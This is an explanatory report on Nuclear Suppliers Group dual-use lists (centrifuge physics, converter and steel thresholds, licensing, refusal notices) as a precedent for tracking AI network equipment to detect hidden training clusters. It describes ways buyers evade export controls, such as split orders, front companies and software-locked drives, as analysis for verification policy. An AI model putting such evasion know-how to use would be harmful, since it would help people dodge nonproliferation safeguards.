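# Nuclear dual-use lists as a precedent for tracking AI network equipment

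## Hidden facilities and the purchases that can reveal them

Nuclear dual-use lists cover industrial goods that governments control because the goods can serve a nuclear weapons program as well as an ordinary factory. Examples include certain grades of steel, vacuum pumps, and frequency converters, which set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its electricity supply. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of exporting states, agrees on the lists, and each member enforces them through its own export licenses. Licensing lets a government refuse a sale and also leaves a record. A strange order for a listed part may be the first outward sign that somebody is building a secret uranium enrichment plant.

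The record interests some AI researchers. If states agreed to limit the training of powerful AI systems, a government or company might secretly build a data center to evade the limit, and it would have to buy the equipment from someone. No such agreement is in force. The question is whether purchases of optical transceivers and network switches, which carry data between AI chips, could then serve as a warning, as purchases of centrifuge parts have.

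### Enriched uranium and the gas centrifuge

Producing fissile material, which sustains the chain reaction, is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). A state can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. Only 0.71 percent of it is the fissile isotope, uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 2 to 5 percent, according to *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), a training manual for nuclear inspectors. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent upward, and bomb designers want about 90 percent.

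The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers exploit the difference in weight instead. They turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a gas centrifuge: a thin-walled upright cylinder, the rotor, that spins very fast inside an airless casing. The spin presses the heavier molecules a little harder against the wall. Wood and colleagues give the size of the effect as

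$$\alpha_0 = \exp\left[\frac{(M_2 - M_1)\,v^2}{2RT}\right]$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the molecular weights of the two kinds of gas, $v$ is the speed of the rotor wall, $R$ the gas constant and $T$ the temperature. The weights differ by only 3 grams per mole. At room temperature and 350 meters per second, a speed that aluminum rotors can reach, $\alpha_0$ comes to about 1.08, so the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is some 8 percent higher at the axis than at the wall. A vertical circulation inside the rotor builds this up along its length, and complete machines typically reach a separation factor (the ratio in the enriched stream divided by the ratio in the waste stream) of 1.2 to 1.5.

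Even a centrifuge with a separation factor of 1.5 enriches uranium only slightly. In Whitaker's example, natural uranium enters the machine at 0.71 percent uranium-235 and leaves as one stream at 0.87 percent and another at 0.58 percent. Operators therefore pass the richer stream through a series of further stages, called a cascade. Eleven stages take Whitaker's uranium to 2.87 percent, which is reactor fuel. Each machine also handles less than 2 kilograms of uranium a day, so every stage needs many machines in parallel, from 1,405 where the feed enters down to 102 at the product end. Producing 80 kilograms of fuel-grade uranium a day takes 7,896 centrifuges. In *Enrichment Cascades*, Barzashka and Oelrich also put the number of centrifuges in a typical plant in the thousands.

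The same centrifuges can also make bomb material. Whitaker's example implies that about 35 stages above the feed point would bring natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235, and Wood and colleagues give 30 to 40 for first-generation centrifuges. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Whitaker's rule of thumb is 5,000 units for a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, which contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and which inspectors treat as roughly one weapon's worth. The example plant performs about 102,000 units a year, enough for twenty such quantities. Each of its machines contributes just under 13 units a year, so fewer than 400 could produce one weapon's worth in a year. At 5 units each, the bottom of Whitaker's range, it would take 1,000 machines. A hidden plant can therefore be far smaller than a commercial one, but it still needs hundreds of identical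 machines.

A centrifuge's output climbs steeply with rotor speed, and the speed a rotor can survive depends on its strength relative to its weight. Builders therefore want high-strength aluminum, carbon fiber or maraging steel, a very strong nickel-rich steel that aerospace firms and toolmakers also buy. The frequency of the power supply sets the motor's speed, so the plant needs frequency converters. It also needs vacuum pumps for the casings, and pipes and valves that resist uranium hexafluoride, which corrodes many metals. All of these items have some civilian use, so the NSG lists define them by technical thresholds.

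### What inspectors can see

Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty never to make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-related body, checks this promise through safeguards. States declare their nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and inspectors visit to count and weigh the material, take samples and install cameras.

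*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the basic safeguards agreements worked at the sites a state had declared but left secret sites largely out of reach, and how Iraq used secret sites to come close to a weapon in the early 1990s. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a state reports more, including some exports, and inspectors may ask to visit almost any location. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had a protocol in force by the end of 2024. Inspectors still need a reason to pick a particular building, however, and Baker finds that it mostly comes from tips that national intelligence agencies choose to share.

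Ruling out secret sites is slow. For 2025, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, but it had not finished evaluating 63 others with an Additional Protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The 63 include states where nobody expects to find anything, so an unfinished evaluation does not make a state a suspect.

Even after a country declares a facility, inspectors may not know exactly where it is. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the Israeli and American bombing campaign began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

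Centrifuge plants are hard to detect from outside. Wood and colleagues put a typical plant's power use at about 160 watts per square meter, comparable to a food-service building and too little for infrared imaging to pick out. Most of the pipework runs below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out, and what does escape is undetectable beyond a few kilometers. The building can look like any other industrial shed. But its owner can hardly avoid acquiring the parts, and unless the country can make them all, it must import some of them.

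### What a training cluster needs

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers as it processes an enormous amount of data. For the largest models, the job is too big for one chip, so developers divide it among thousands of specialized chips. At each step, the chips compute their shares and must exchange results before they can continue. A chip does no useful work while it waits for data from the others, so a slow network would leave much of an expensive machine idle. A training cluster therefore includes both the chips and the fast network that connects them.

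The two kinds of network parts that matter here are optical transceivers and switches. Copper cable can connect neighboring machines, but longer links use optical fiber. Because a chip's signals are electrical, a fiber link needs an optical transceiver at each end. This plug-in module converts electrical signals to light and back. A switch takes in data from one machine and routes it to another. The number of ports on a switch is its radix, and a switch with a higher radix can join more machines. When a cluster outgrows a single switch, the builder links switches together, which requires more fibers and transceivers. An order for transceivers and switches therefore gives a rough idea of how much the buyer is connecting. It gives a much poorer idea of the purpose, because cloud services and telephone companies use them too.

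Some of the network equipment may never appear as a separate order. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some of the hardware that carries data between AI chips is proprietary or comes in the same package as the chips.

Proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips and treat network equipment as a secondary clue at most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that verifiers follow AI chips through the supply chain and into smuggling networks and repair shops. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes joint monitoring of data-center gates, also mainly to track chips. Baker and colleagues mention information from data-center suppliers, because data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, but they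 class it among 15 supplementary measures that are too narrow or too easy to evade to rely on alone.

The best reason to track network equipment is that chip tracking will miss some chips. A developer who stockpiled chips before an agreement, or bought them from smugglers, might make no further chip purchases that anyone could notice, but would still need network equipment to connect them. Tracking that equipment helps only if the developer did not stockpile it too.

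### From an order to an address

Suppose a small trading firm orders 1,000 frequency converters that can drive motors at centrifuge speeds. The firm owns no factory, so it is presumably buying for someone else, and it may be a front company hiding the real customer. The state where it operates has declared no enrichment plant, and no known manufacturer there uses motors of that kind. The converters are to go to a warehouse outside a provincial town. There may be an innocent explanation, but analysts can now ask about the order and look into the warehouse.

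The IAEA's nuclear trade analysts compare the quantities, dates, suppliers and recipients in trade information with what the state has declared, and the agency asks the government about any discrepancies. Where an Additional Protocol applies, inspectors can also ask to visit a site and wipe surfaces for uranium particles, which can provide physical evidence for a suspicion raised by trade records.

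Baker recounts a case from Syria, whose atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral used in radiation shielding, between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its use as acid filtration. The Syrian agency had deliveries stopped after the destruction of a building at Dair Alzour, where the IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor. The purchases strengthened the case against Syria because the stated purpose, the paperwork and the timing did not agree, but they did not lead inspectors to the site, which was already in ruins. Purchase records will often be useful as supporting evidence of this kind.

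For AI, the chain could start with a firm that runs no known data center but orders thousands of transceivers and high-radix switches. If the delivery address matched no declared facility, inspectors would have a candidate for a visit. They would probably have other clues too, since thousands of AI chips use a lot of power and give it off as heat. Baker and colleagues include infrared satellite images among their supplementary measures, but warn that well-hidden sites would be hard to detect by satellite and that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters. Spreading out training would also split one conspicuous order into several less noticeable ones.

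An analyst can learn more from a purchase when the item has few uses. Buying a part that fits a centrifuge and little else is strong evidence of a centrifuge program, whereas buying a part that fits any factory hardly narrows the search. The number of innocent buyers also matters, because an item can suit a hidden facility perfectly and still go almost entirely to legitimate users. When the share of buyers running a hidden facility (the base rate) is tiny, most alarms are false.

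Detection also depends on who sells the item and whether the sale is reported. A few specialist manufacturers in cooperative countries may know their customers and notice an unusual one. This is much harder in a market with many resellers, or when the suspected country makes the item itself. An exporter of a listed nuclear item must apply for a license, so at least one government learns of the order before the goods leave. For network equipment, analysts would depend on whatever reporting requirements an AI agreement created, and on whether those covered domestic sales as well as exports.

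## What the nuclear lists say about frequency converters, maraging steel and vacuum pumps

The NSG keeps two lists because no single test works for both nuclear equipment and ordinary industrial goods. Its trigger list covers nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it. A finished centrifuge rotor belongs there because it has no other use. Exporting anything on the list triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country, hence the name.

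The design test does not cover ordinary industrial goods that could also be used for enrichment. A company that makes motor drives for machine tools has not designed them for uranium enrichment, even if they would run a centrifuge well. The NSG has a separate dual-use list for such goods, which defines them by measurable properties such as strength, speed or size. An exporter can usually check these properties on a data sheet without knowing anything about centrifuges.

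The trigger list is fourteen years older than the dual-use list. The NSG's history of itself, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), begins with a nuclear explosion in 1974 that showed a buyer could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The explosion was India's, though the text doesn't name the country. Seven supplier countries began meeting in London in 1975, and the group published its trigger list in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991.

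Export controls did not stop Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from buying industrial goods that were on no NSG list and using them to build equipment that was listed. A committee at the treaty's 1990 review conference had already asked suppliers to coordinate controls on items that the treaty's wording did not cover. NSG members agreed on the dual-use list at Warsaw in 1992. It had about 65 items, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification. The contents pages of the list's 2019 edition show 70 entries for equipment and materials, so the list has hardly grown.

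The NSG says it words its dual-use entries narrowly, to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable". An item can stop being controllable while remaining just as useful to a weapons program. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from VCDNP, a Vienna research center on disarmament, describes how the group's technical experts also discuss removing controls on goods that have become too widely available. A control list for AI network equipment would raise the same question of when an item has become too widely available to control.

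The thresholds below are from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023). An item needs a license only if it meets every condition in its row.

| Item | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Frequency converter | Multiphase output of 40 volt-amperes or more; operation at 600 Hz or more; frequency control better than 0.2 percent |
| Maraging steel | Capable of a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals or more at 20 °C; pieces with every dimension at or below 75 mm are exempt |
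| Vacuum pump | Inlet throat of 380 mm or more; pumping speed of 15 cubic meters per second or more; ultimate vacuum better than 13.3 millipascals |
| Bellows-sealed scroll pump | Inlet flow of 50 cubic meters per hour or more; pressure ratio of 2:1 or more; all surfaces that touch the gas made of certain materials, such as aluminum, stainless steel or nickel |

### Where the 600 hertz comes from

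Of the three conditions on frequency converters, the 600 Hz condition accounts for nearly all the exclusions. The other two exclude very little. Forty volt-amperes is roughly what an incandescent light bulb draws. Frequency control of 0.2 percent means staying within 2 Hz at 1,000 Hz, and a modern drive with a digital clock is much more precise than that.

Its logic follows from the geometry of a spinning tube. The wall of a rotor with diameter $d$ that turns $f$ times a second moves at

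$$v = \pi d f$$

The simplest kind of AC motor has two magnetic poles, and its rotor turns once per cycle of the current, so $f$ is also the frequency of the supply. On 50 Hz mains power, the wall of a rotor 100 mm in diameter moves at about 16 meters per second. At 1,000 Hz it moves at about 314 meters per second, close to the speed of sound in air.

Wood and colleagues' formula for the separation effect has the square of the wall speed inside an exponential. The table applies this formula to a 100 mm rotor at room temperature. Its last column gives the difference between axis and wall before circulation inside the rotor multiplies it.

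| Supply frequency | Wall speed | Separation effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz | 16 m/s | 0.015 percent |
| 400 Hz | 126 m/s | 0.95 percent |
| 600 Hz | 188 m/s | 2.2 percent |
| 1,000 Hz | 314 m/s | 6.1 percent |

Output rises even faster. When the separation effect is small, the separative work a machine can do is proportional to the square of that effect, which is itself roughly proportional to the square of the speed. The theoretical maximum, which the physicist Paul Dirac worked out, therefore rises with the fourth power of the speed. The output of real machines rises with something nearer the square, because faster rotation squeezes the gas into a thin layer against the wall. If these two rates are the limits, a 100 mm centrifuge at 600 Hz delivers between 13 and 36 percent of its output at 1,000 Hz. A builder who bought only 599 Hz drives to stay off the list would need about three to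 eight times as many centrifuges.

The 600 Hz threshold makes sense for narrow centrifuges. It is well above mains frequency and above the 400 Hz that aircraft use, and a narrow centrifuge that runs below it is hardly worth building. A wide rotor needs fewer turns per second to reach the same wall speed. With a two-pole motor, a 599 Hz drive can bring a rotor 186 mm across to 350 meters per second, the speed Wood and colleagues give for aluminum. A 650 mm rotor, the widest that the NSG's centrifuge entries allow for, would reach that speed at 171 Hz. The threshold is therefore much better at catching a first program that copies an old narrow design than an experienced program with wide rotors.

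Many civilian machines also need more than 600 Hz. A two-pole motor turns at 36,000 revolutions a minute at that frequency, and the spindles that grind fine parts or drill circuit boards can run faster. So can turbomolecular pumps, which use spinning blades to produce a high vacuum. Electric car motors turn more slowly but reach the same frequencies because they have more magnetic poles. An eight-pole motor needs 600 Hz at 9,000 revolutions a minute.

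Under the notes to the NSG's entry, a converter intended for a machine tool or a vehicle is controlled only if it would still meet the thresholds once removed. The entry also refers to a general rule, set out in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), under which a controlled part brings the whole product under control when it is the product's "principal element" and the buyer could feasibly remove it. Governments weigh quantity, value and know-how when they apply this rule. On that reading, a crate of car inverters might need a license even though an electric car would not.

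### Drives that a code can unlock

Software often sets a modern converter's top frequency. For example, a drive whose electronics could produce 1,000 Hz may leave the factory limited to 590 Hz. The Nuclear Suppliers Group leaves each government to decide whether a given model meets the thresholds, "taking into account hardware and software constraints". A government may reasonably find that this drive does not meet them, and the exporter can then ship it like other factory equipment.

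One NSG entry controls software and "encryption keys/codes" specially designed to raise an unlisted frequency converter to the listed performance. Another controls software that improves a converter already on the list. Under the 2019 text, an exporter with a license for a piece of equipment may also send the software needed to install or repair it, and later bug fixes, without a new license, as long as the fixes do not improve the equipment's performance.

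This is tidy as law, but it makes an analyst's job much harder. Hundreds of locked drives can cross a border without a nuclear license, and the only licensed item is the unlocking code, a short string of characters that fits in an email. A buyer who gets the code from a friendly technician, or works it out, leaves no record. Software that is in the public domain or on general retail sale is also exempt. It is unclear whether an unlocking program posted openly online would qualify, but customs officers wouldn't see the download either way. Anyone watching for a centrifuge plant therefore also has to track purchases of locked drives, which are far more numerous than purchases of listed ones.

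### Stuxnet as a test of the frequency clue

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is unusual evidence of how much a high-frequency drive can reveal. It spread through Windows computers in search of a particular kind of Siemens industrial controller. Its creators needed it to sabotage only the right machines, so they had it check for a list of features before acting.

Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, engineers at the security company Symantec, analyzed Stuxnet's code in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). The worm checked for at least 33 frequency converters from one or both of two makers, Vacon of Finland and Fararo Paya of Iran. The converters also had to be running between 807 and 1,210 Hz. If these conditions were met, the worm briefly raised the frequency to 1,410 Hz, later dropped it to 2 Hz, and then restored it to 1,064 Hz.

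The last number, 1,064 Hz, pointed to Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It was the nominal frequency of the IR-1, the centrifuge that Iran ran there, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a report from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear programs. The IR-1's rotor is about 100 mm wide, so its wall moves at 334 meters per second at 1,064 Hz. At 1,410 Hz it moves at 443 meters per second, about as fast as an aluminum rotor can go before it breaks.

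This is good evidence because Symantec's engineers were outsiders who began without knowing the target, and the frequency led them to the right industry. After working out the frequency range, they noted that American regulators already controlled exports of drives above 600 Hz because of their use in enrichment, and they asked readers what else might run at such speeds.

An export official has less information than the worm had. The worm could read the frequency at which the drives were running, whereas an order shows only what they are capable of, and a drive rated for 1,200 Hz may only ever run a spindle at 700 Hz. A machine-tool builder could easily order thirty-three drives. Stuxnet's creators also knew which makers' drives to look for, presumably because they had good intelligence about the plant. Fararo Paya was an Iranian company, so its sales to an Iranian plant needed no export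 license. The frequency range is informative mostly in combination with the number of drives and the place where they run, and a purchase record may give only the number.

### Maraging steel and the limits of a strength test

The steel entry has a physical basis too. The tension in a thin spinning wall is the density of the material times the square of the wall speed. The highest speed a rotor can survive is therefore

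$$v_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{\rho}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the tensile strength and $\rho$ the density. Maraging steel has a density of about 8,000 kilograms per cubic meter. At the listed strength of 1,950 megapascals, the formula gives a little over 490 meters per second, before any safety margin. Compared with the 350 meters per second of an aluminum rotor, that would mean two to four times the output from a machine of the same length, by the same square and fourth-power limits as before.

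The entry covers steel "capable of" this strength, before or after heat treatment. Mills sell maraging steel in a soft state, and a workshop machines it and then hardens it in a furnace for several hours. If the rule counted only the steel's strength at delivery, a buyer could order it soft and stay under the threshold. The aluminum entry has the same wording.

Pieces of maraging steel are exempt only if every dimension is 75 mm or less, so a thin rod a meter long is still on the list. The list's controls on machines that wind carbon-fiber tubes and dies that form rotor bellows (flexible joints between rotor sections) also start at an inside diameter of 75 mm. A piece of steel small enough to be exempt is too small to serve as a rotor tube of any size that concerns the NSG.

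A steel's strength is a poorer clue to its purpose than a converter's frequency. Steelmakers name the common grades of maraging steel by their strength in thousands of pounds per square inch, so grade 250 has a strength of about 1,720 megapascals and grade 300 about 2,070. The threshold falls between them, so the entry covers grade 300 but not grade 250, even when the buyer makes aircraft parts or molds. The entry also has no minimum quantity. An analyst therefore has to consider the amount, the shape and the customer. A set of thin-walled tubes ordered by a trading company deserves much more attention than a block ordered by a toolmaker.

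### The pumps that a centrifuge plant can buy freely

The main vacuum-pump entry would miss most of the pumps in a centrifuge plant because its thresholds, a 380 mm throat and a pumping speed of 15 cubic meters per second, are too high. Pumps that large suit big vacuum tanks, such as those in electromagnetic separators, which the same list also covers. These separators enrich uranium by bending a beam of charged atoms in a magnetic field.

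A centrifuge casing needs a good vacuum, but modest pumps can maintain it because little gas remains beyond small leaks once the plant has emptied the casing. A typical turbomolecular pump with a 250 mm inlet moves about 2 cubic meters a second, which puts it below the entry's thresholds for inlet size and pumping speed. The pumps that do the first rough emptying, such as oil-sealed rotary pumps, do not reach the vacuum the entry requires. The trigger list covers the small molecular pump inside the centrifuge because that part has no other use. Most of the other pumps are laboratory and factory equipment, and only the catch-all control could require a license for them.

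The scroll-pump entry is closer to what a centrifuge plant needs. In a scroll pump, one spiral orbits inside another and pushes pockets of gas toward the outlet. The entry covers only pumps with a bellows seal and a flow above 50 cubic meters an hour, which is less than a thousandth of the threshold for large vacuum pumps. The metal bellows keeps the gas entirely away from the lubricated parts and the outside air, which matters because uranium hexafluoride reacts with both oil and moisture.

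A buyer can get around the scroll pump threshold by buying several smaller pumps. Two pumps rated at 30 cubic meters an hour do the work of one rated at 60, whereas no number of 500 Hz converters will add up to a 1,000 Hz one. A threshold is harder to avoid when it covers a property that the builder needs and cannot get by combining smaller units. Data traffic is closer to the pumps, since a builder can often replace one fast link with several slower ones, though this takes more money and space. An entry for network equipment based on speed alone would therefore have the same weakness as the scroll pump entry.

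### How slowly the numbers change

The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States*, an index of the published guidelines, dates the first dual-use text to September 1992 and the twelfth revision to July 2022. Revision 13 followed on April 21, 2026, according to a presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). Most of the changes made in these thirteen revisions over about 34 years did not affect the best-known entries.

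The thresholds for converters, maraging steel and both kinds of pump are the same in the 2019 and 2023 texts, including the note on small pieces of steel. In 2019 the members added an entry on targets for making tritium, a hydrogen isotope used in some weapons. They also deleted an entry on heavy-water equipment that the trigger list had come to cover, and updated a unit of mass. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) lists that year's amendments to the entries on catalysts, distillation columns and composite tubes. The change the presentation reports from the 2025 meeting concerned turboexpanders, which cool gas by letting it expand.

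The largest overhaul came between 2010 and 2013, when technical experts reviewed both lists and members agreed on 54 amendments. Before the overhaul, the converter entry covered drives that operated between 600 and 2,000 Hz with frequency control better than 0.1 percent. The new version kept the 600 Hz minimum but removed the upper limit and loosened the control figure to 0.2 percent, which brought in more drives.

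The 600 Hz floor for frequency converters can stay the same for decades because it rests on the physics of rotors, and uranium hexafluoride is no easier to separate than it was in 1992. However, fast spindles and electric cars have made high frequencies more common in civilian equipment, so the floor now covers more harmless equipment than it once did. A fixed threshold for AI network equipment would go out of date both because the civilian market changes and because the hardware a training cluster needs changes with every generation of chips.

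Even an agreed change can take years to reach all the related entries. The 2010–2013 review raised the maximum diameter of centrifuges in the NSG's trigger list from 400 to 650 mm. The dual-use entry on carbon-fiber tubes, the raw form of an advanced rotor, kept its 400 mm limit until July 2023. For a decade, the dual-use entry therefore didn't cover a general-purpose tube 500 mm across, although the tube was the right size for a centrifuge on the trigger list. The entry on dies for rotor bellows still had the 400 mm limit in 2019.

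Members then have to put the change into national law. The NSG works by consensus among 48 governments and posts the agreed changes on its website after each annual meeting. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines* page, it sends them to the IAEA for official publication only every three years, and each state may choose whether to wait for the website posting or the IAEA publication. A state that waited for the IAEA would have had no reason to act on the wider carbon-fiber tubes until April 2026. The United States was slow by either measure with an earlier set of changes. It adopted the June 2019 amendments in August 2023, together with those of 2022, according to WTTL's *Commerce Control List Nuclear Suppliers Group Update* (2023).

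## How a purchase becomes a warning

The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not track goods. According to the history of the group that the IAEA circulated in 2026, it has no inspectors, formal secretariat or general budget, and it never votes on whether to allow a sale. VCDNP points out that the group also does not check how accurately its members apply the lists. The closest thing to a shared record is a database of refused exports, which the United States runs for the members.

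An odd purchase therefore becomes a warning only if someone in a sales office, a ministry or a customs post notices it and reports it. The trading firm in the earlier example wants 1,000 frequency converters but owns no factory. Suppose the model can run at 1,000 Hz, which puts it on the dual-use list, and the manufacturer is in an NSG country.

### The inquiry

The firm starts by asking for a price. Its email gives a model, a quantity, a company name and perhaps a delivery town. This request doesn't require a license, so only the buyer and the manufacturer's sales department have the information.

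The seller is well placed to spot a suspicious order. An engineer buying drives for a real factory has a particular motor in mind and can talk about it, while somebody buying for a hidden customer may have only a list of specifications. *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020), a collection of smuggling cases, counts the first contact with a supplier as the earliest point at which someone can catch an illicit order. The later points are the customer check, licensing, shipping, customs and payment.

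Companies that are careless risk fines of up to $100 million, blacklisting and the loss of export privileges, according to *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen 2009), written by the then head of the IAEA's trade-analysis unit. Tarvainen also argues that companies do more good by refusing suspicious-looking buyers than by mechanically checking their products against the control lists. A wary salesperson can stop an order even when the goods are unlisted.

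If the salesperson ignores the email, the company has protected itself, but nobody else learns of the inquiry and the buyer writes to the next manufacturer. Ten manufacturers could each have one strange email on file without knowing about the other nine. A government that received all ten could see a single buyer looking for thousands of centrifuge-grade drives. That depends on employees taking the trouble to report sales that never happened, and they have little encouragement to do so because most odd inquiries presumably have dull explanations.

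### The license and the approval that nobody else sees

To make the sale, the manufacturer must apply to its government for an export license. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), the government should first obtain a statement from the end user saying how and where the goods will be used, and an assurance that neither the goods nor copies of them will be used for a nuclear explosive or in an unsafeguarded enrichment plant. If the destination country does not follow the guidelines, the government should also obtain a promise that nobody will re-export the goods without the exporting government's consent.

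At this step the government records an address. It is the most useful information so far for anyone looking for a hidden plant, but the buyer supplies it and may be lying.

The guidelines give licensing officers nine factors to weigh. One is whether the goods suit the stated use and the stated use suits the buyer. If the trading firm names a town waterworks as the end user, an officer with some engineering knowledge will notice that water pumps run near mains frequency and don't need 1,000 Hz. A cleverer firm would name a maker of high-speed spindles, and the officer would have to find out whether that company exists and could use 1,000 drives. Several other factors concern reputation: whether the buyer has taken part in secret procurement, whether another government has refused it the same goods, and whether the buyer's country keeps its non-proliferation promises.

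The officer can consult other departments, including intelligence services that may have information about the firm that the manufacturer could not get. The national government alone then decides, and it usually approves the export. According to figures in VCDNP's brief, export controls of all kinds covered 2 percent of the European Union's exports in 2022, and governments refused 0.04 percent of all exports, or about a fiftieth of the controlled trade.

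An approval creates a better record than a refusal because it gives the buyer, quantity, purpose and place for goods that actually leave the country. Yet that record normally stays with the government that issued the approval. There is a precedent for sharing such records, but only for nuclear equipment proper. Members of the Zangger Committee, an informal group of 39 supplier states that interprets the Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause on exports, exchange confidential annual returns. According to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), they tell one another every April about actual exports, or licenses, to states without nuclear weapons that are outside the treaty. The dual-use guidelines don't provide for such returns and only call on governments to exchange relevant information "as necessary and appropriate".

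A patient buyer can use this gap by splitting an order. If the buyer went through ten firms to order 100 converters each from manufacturers in ten different countries, every order might look reasonable and be approved, and no government would know that one buyer had acquired 1,000. Any scheme for AI network equipment that shared refusals but not approved or completed sales would miss split orders in the same way.

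### The refusal notice

If the licensing officer instead refuses the license, the government notifies the other members. *A Study for the Review of Export License* (Choi and Yang, 2012), written from the viewpoint of South Korea's export-control institute, describes how the group's contact point then prepares a letter, enters it in the database and emails every registered user.

If the firm then tries a manufacturer in a second country, a licensing officer there searches the database and finds the notice that another member has refused an "essentially identical" export. The officer's government must consult the one that refused before it can approve the sale. This rule is meant to prevent what officials call undercutting, in which one government's exporters win business that another government turned down on security grounds. The refusing government has no veto, so the second government could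 still approve the sale after hearing the reasons.

Choi and Yang counted 440 notices from 1993 to June 2012. The busiest years were 2007, with 43, and 2008, with 47, while 2011 had only 17. Twenty governments, fewer than half of the membership, had sent at least one, and Germany had sent 153. Machine tools were the most common item, with 121 notices, followed by machines that wind carbon-fiber parts with 31, high-pressure presses with 24, and vacuum furnaces with 18. Choi and Yang don't name frequency converters, so there were probably few notices about them.

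| Reason for refusal | Notices |
|---|---|
| Possible use in developing nuclear weapons | 257 |
| Possible use outside safeguarded facilities | 77 |
| Buyer already on a list of illicit traders | 63 |
| Unclear final use | 11 |
| Possible transfer to a third country | 7 |

The trading firm with its provincial warehouse belongs in the last two rows, which together hold 18 notices, or 4 percent of the total. In most of the other cases, governments seem to have refused a buyer or country they already distrusted. The classification is coarse, though, and an officer who found a false end use in a suspect country may well have recorded it as a weapons concern.

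India was the destination in 142 notices, Iran in 127, Pakistan in 52 and Israel in 45. India, Pakistan and Israel, which together account for more than half of the notices, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Refusing them machine tools may have slowed their weapons programs, but it could hardly have revealed a breach of a treaty they had not joined. Iran is the case that resembles a hidden AI cluster, because it had joined the treaty and had to make declarations to the IAEA. North Korea, which first tested a nuclear device in 2006, appears only three times, most likely because it bought through others or from countries outside the group. The United Arab Emirates appears eight times, which Choi and Yang attribute to its use as a transit point for goods bound elsewhere.

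The database also fails when the second order doesn't resemble the first. A front company can apply under a new name, as Pakistan's did, and a slightly different model may not count as essentially identical. Governments outside the NSG can adopt its lists voluntarily, but they gain no rights in the group and do not receive the notices. VCDNP reported in 2025 that members were sharing less as relations between some of them worsened. Russia, China and the United States all belong to the NSG, and a government is unlikely to tell a rival that it suspects a buyer if the notice might reveal how those suspicions arose.

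### When the item is on no list

The firm may instead order software-locked 590 Hz drives, which normally need no nuclear license. The sale can then be legally stopped only under the catch-all control, which the NSG added to its guidelines in 2004. This control requires a license for an unlisted item that is, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons program.

The catch-all control can take effect in two ways. An exporter that knows or suspects the purpose of a purchase may apply for a license, or an official who learns something about the trading firm may tell the country's converter manufacturers that sales to it now need approval. The control lets a government act on a suspicion, but someone has to have one first, and thousands of locked drives will be exported without question if nobody has a reason to ask.

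The catch-all paragraph is also narrower than its reputation suggests. The guidelines distinguish a "nuclear explosive activity", which means work on a bomb or its parts, from an "unsafeguarded nuclear fuel-cycle activity", which includes running a secret enrichment plant. The rules for listed items mention both, but the catch-all mentions only the first. A government that read it literally would apply it to drives for a secret enrichment plant only if it believed the drives were also intended for a bomb. Most governments would probably make that connection, and the guidelines let each supplier apply them to other important items.

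Members share refusals under the catch-all control less reliably than refusals for listed goods, because the guidelines require them to share the second kind but only encourage them to share the first. Even a shared refusal may do little, because a manufacturer in the next country the buyer tries has no reason to apply for a license for an unlisted item such as a 590 Hz drive, and without an application no officer searches the database.

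### After the goods leave

If the converters get their license, the manufacturer hands them to a freight company and files a customs declaration listing their value, weight, destination, recipient and product code. The bank that handles the payment has a record of who paid but often knows little about what the payment was for. Customs officers can compare the declaration with the license, but they cannot tell a converter's top frequency by opening the crate.

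The product code leaves out most of the details that made the order interesting. Countries classify traded goods under a common system, and its six-digit code for frequency converters covers static converters in general, including phone chargers and laptop power supplies. National trade statistics add up the shipments under each code by country and period, without company names, so a thousand centrifuge-grade drives can't be picked out of the total.

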